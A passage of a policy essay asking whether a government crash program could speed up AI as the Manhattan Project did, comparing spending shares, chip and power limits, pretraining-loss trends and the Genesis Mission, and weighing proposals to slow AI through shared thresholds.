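At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP, which Levin and Maas calculated in 2020 was equivalent to about $80 billion a year. They thought a sprint toward AGI would cost more than private companies could afford. By 2025 the same share of GDP was $122 billion, but Berg and Ho projected that spending on AI hardware in the United States would average about $230 billion a year even without a national project.

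| | Annual spending, at 2025 GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Projected US spending on AI hardware | $230 billion | 0.75% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | $244 billion | 0.8% |

The $230 billion is extrapolated from past chip sales, so actual spending could differ, but it would have to be almost 50% lower to fall below the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. In most of the earlier cases, the shock provided money that nobody had been willing to spend before. With AI, companies were already on course to spend nearly twice the Manhattan Project's share for commercial reasons.

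If the government added $122 billion a year, total spending would rise by about half. That would make training runs about 1.5 times larger, if manufacturers could supply the chips. Runs are growing fourfold a year, so this increase equals only about four months of growth. If manufacturers couldn't supply the chips, much of the money would go into higher prices.

The gain is smaller still because better methods also reduce the computing power a model needs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, though the estimates are very uncertain. If it falls threefold a year while training runs grow fourfold, progress is equivalent to a twelvefold increase in computing power each year, and pooling the country's chips saves about seven months instead of a year.

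### What a government could speed up, and what it could not

In an emergency, a government could do things that companies cannot, such as using the Defense Production Act to put a project's orders for gas turbines ahead of other customers' and to take electricity from nearby power stations. Building power plants of more than 3 gigawatts normally takes about five years. Berg and Ho think government backing could shorten this a great deal, but they see less room for improvement in power than in data centers. Companies already build data centers very fast. xAI built its Colossus computer cluster (unrelated to the codebreaking machine) in just over four months.

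The government could also make labs share their research, as it did with penicillin producers and rubber companies. If two labs have different methods that each halve the computing power a model needs, combining the methods might cut the requirement to a quarter. But the rubber companies seem to have held back their best work, and AI labs would have the same reason to. The secrecy that Aschenbrenner expects would also make it harder for researchers outside the project to build on its results.

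Merging the labs would have another drawback. They now pursue rival approaches under separate leaders, but a single organization would tend to follow its leaders' preferred line of research, as earlier programs did. If that line turned out to be wrong, the larger training run might not make up for the loss of the other approaches.

Some AI research is hard to speed up. Before a very large training run, researchers do a series of smaller ones to find problems, and they need the results of each before planning the next. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. A pooled project would have far more chips but could not run all of these tests at once.

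New chip factories would probably come too late to help a program meant to last two or three years. The wartime rubber program had top priority and used a known process, but its largest butadiene plants still took about two years to build, and chip factories are more complicated. A program started in response to a shock in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on chips from existing factories.

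A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could lead the US government to start a crash AI program and also cut off the chips it needed. The US faced a similar problem when it lost its supply of Asian rubber in the Second World War, but it could make synthetic rubber from its own oil and grain.

### A baseline that keeps moving

Estimating how much a crisis sped up a technology requires estimating when it would have arrived otherwise, and this has become very hard to do for AI. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times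 as fast.

At the new rate, loss falls as much in six months as it used to in three and a half years. No war or crash program caused this speedup. If the government had started a crash program in February 2026, it could have claimed credit for a sevenfold speedup that would have happened anyway.

The fast rate may not last. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use spare computing power, so the improvements arrived together. If so, the company was partly catching up to where it would have been without the delay. This is plausible, and it is a good reason not to extend the new trend far into the future.

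Loss is also only a partial measure of AI progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of ability show no matching break in trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in one of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly doubled from April 2024, around the time labs began training models to reason. The sevenfold speedup in loss in 2026 therefore has no counterpart in the index, which continued the faster trend that began in 2024. An estimate of how much a shock in 2026 had sped up AI would depend heavily on which measure was used.

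### The conditions one by one

The table rates AI on the seven conditions used to compare earlier crash programs. These ratings are judgments too.

| Condition | AI in late 2026 | What a shock could change |
|---|---|---|
| Known principle | Yes for better models, no for reliable control | Little |
| One measurable goal | Partly | The government could set a target, perhaps a bad one |
| Ready buyer | Yes, private investors and customers | The government could replace private money if it ran out |
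| Movable resources | Partly | Chips and electricity could move from other uses |
| Parallel approaches | Yes, in competing labs | A merger could reduce them |
| One authority | No | The government could create one |
| Relaxed rules | Partly | Power projects could go ahead sooner |

#### A known principle

Labs have repeatedly made models more capable by improving pretraining and then adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Further progress of this kind is clearly achievable. Nobody has shown that these methods will lead to AGI, but the case that they will looks much stronger than it did when Levin and Maas wrote.

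Conditions are worse for alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Kaplan writes of "our uncertainties about alignment", and labs have no method they know will work for systems much more capable than people. In the earlier cases, urgency and money helped people develop known principles much more than they helped them find missing ones. A crash program for AI might therefore speed up capabilities more than the means of controlling them.

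#### A measurable goal

AGI has no test of success as obvious as whether a bomb explodes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes loss as a common measure. Loss is precise, and it has remained useful while models outgrew many other tests. But it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general ability. A government could therefore meet a target for loss and still miss much of what it wanted, just as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation might have made barrels of fuel without learning much.

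#### A ready buyer

Unlike wartime radar or synthetic rubber, AI already has plenty of private money, so a new government buyer would make less difference.

That could change if investors lost confidence. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) describes the AI boom as dependent on junk bonds and improvised financial engineering. If a market crash cut off this funding, the government might become the only buyer able to sustain projects at their current size. AI would then be more like synthetic fuels in the 1980s, and its progress would depend on whether officials still thought it worth the cost.

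#### Spare capacity

In 1940 most American physicists were not working on weapons, so OSRD could quickly move them to radar and the bomb. Today many of the people best suited to AI already work on it, and nearly all of the chips best suited to AI are already used for it. A government could bring in more scientists from other fields, but they would need time to learn.

The largest reserve is probably the computing power that labs use to serve their customers. Berg and Ho's calculation in effect assumes that a single training run could have almost all of the country's AI chips for 100 days. That would interrupt services that many businesses rely on and most other AI research. A country might accept this in a war, but probably not in response to a vaguer threat.

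### The case against the comparison

American officials often compare AI to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a similar program to acquire AGI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. She does accept the comparison in one respect, which is that both technologies can give one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm from AI would come later and less directly, when other people misused the model.

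Tooze objects to the comparison with the Manhattan Project on economic grounds. The project was a secret government program, while profit-seeking companies and financial markets are paying for AI. He repeats a colleague's remark that ending the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. This seems right. Roosevelt could have stopped the bomb by cutting off its funds, but a president who wanted to stop AI would have to overrule companies that much of the economy now depends on.

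Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, calls the nuclear comparison counterproductive and prefers the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA. The project is an attractive model of cooperation, but according to Levin and Maas it took 13 years and cost about $400 million a year in 2020 dollars. It had no rival comparable to Germany or the Soviet Union, and far less money was at stake than there is for AI companies now.

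These objections show that the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to who controls AI and how to govern it. They are less relevant to how fast a crash program could move, which depends more on chips, power and knowledge. But the way people describe AI could still affect how fast it develops, because officials who believe they are in a race for a new atomic bomb are more likely to start a crash program.

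### The Genesis Mission

The US government's attempt at a Manhattan Project for AI has been far more modest than that name suggests. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 under the Department of Energy, which descends from the agencies that built the atomic bomb. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within ten years.

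About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by its first anniversary, and industry had committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in a single year, that would be about 4% of the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending, scaled to today's GDP.

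The money is also spread over many projects. In July 2026 officials chose 278 from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). The first year's total reached 297 in October, when the Department of Energy announced $159 million for 12 of the more advanced projects, an average of about $13 million each (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). One team is simulating a fusion device, another is designing enzymes, and a third is seeking better ways to extract rare-earth elements. These projects apply AI to science, and the program does not aim to build a more powerful general model.

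Congress has not treated the Genesis Mission as an emergency. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft included about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said "We are limited by funding" and described the mission as a decade-long effort.

Genesis could still be very useful as a broad program of scientific research, and one year is too short to judge it. Its structure resembles OSRD's wide portfolio more than the Manhattan Project, but there is no war to make Congress fund it. The official comparison with the Manhattan Project has not been enough to bring Genesis the money or urgency of a crash program.

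### A shock could also slow AI down

Most of the earlier shocks made people want a technology sooner. An attack or a serious accident involving AI might make them want more control over it instead, and some people building AI are already asking for ways to slow down. Pachocki has proposed that labs adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

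Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees problems with relying on loss. Two of them, in Lorica's summary, are that labs would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train models. OpenAI's recent history suggests that the second problem is serious. If gw is right, two slow years of pretraining ended in a sudden jump because research had continued. A pause that stopped large training runs but not research might end the same way.

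Rivalry between countries would make slowing down harder. Levin and Maas warned that once governments believe they can sprint to AGI, each will fear that another is about to start, and may start first even if it would rather not. A shock that might lead one country to slow down if it alone were frightened could easily start a race if it frightened several.
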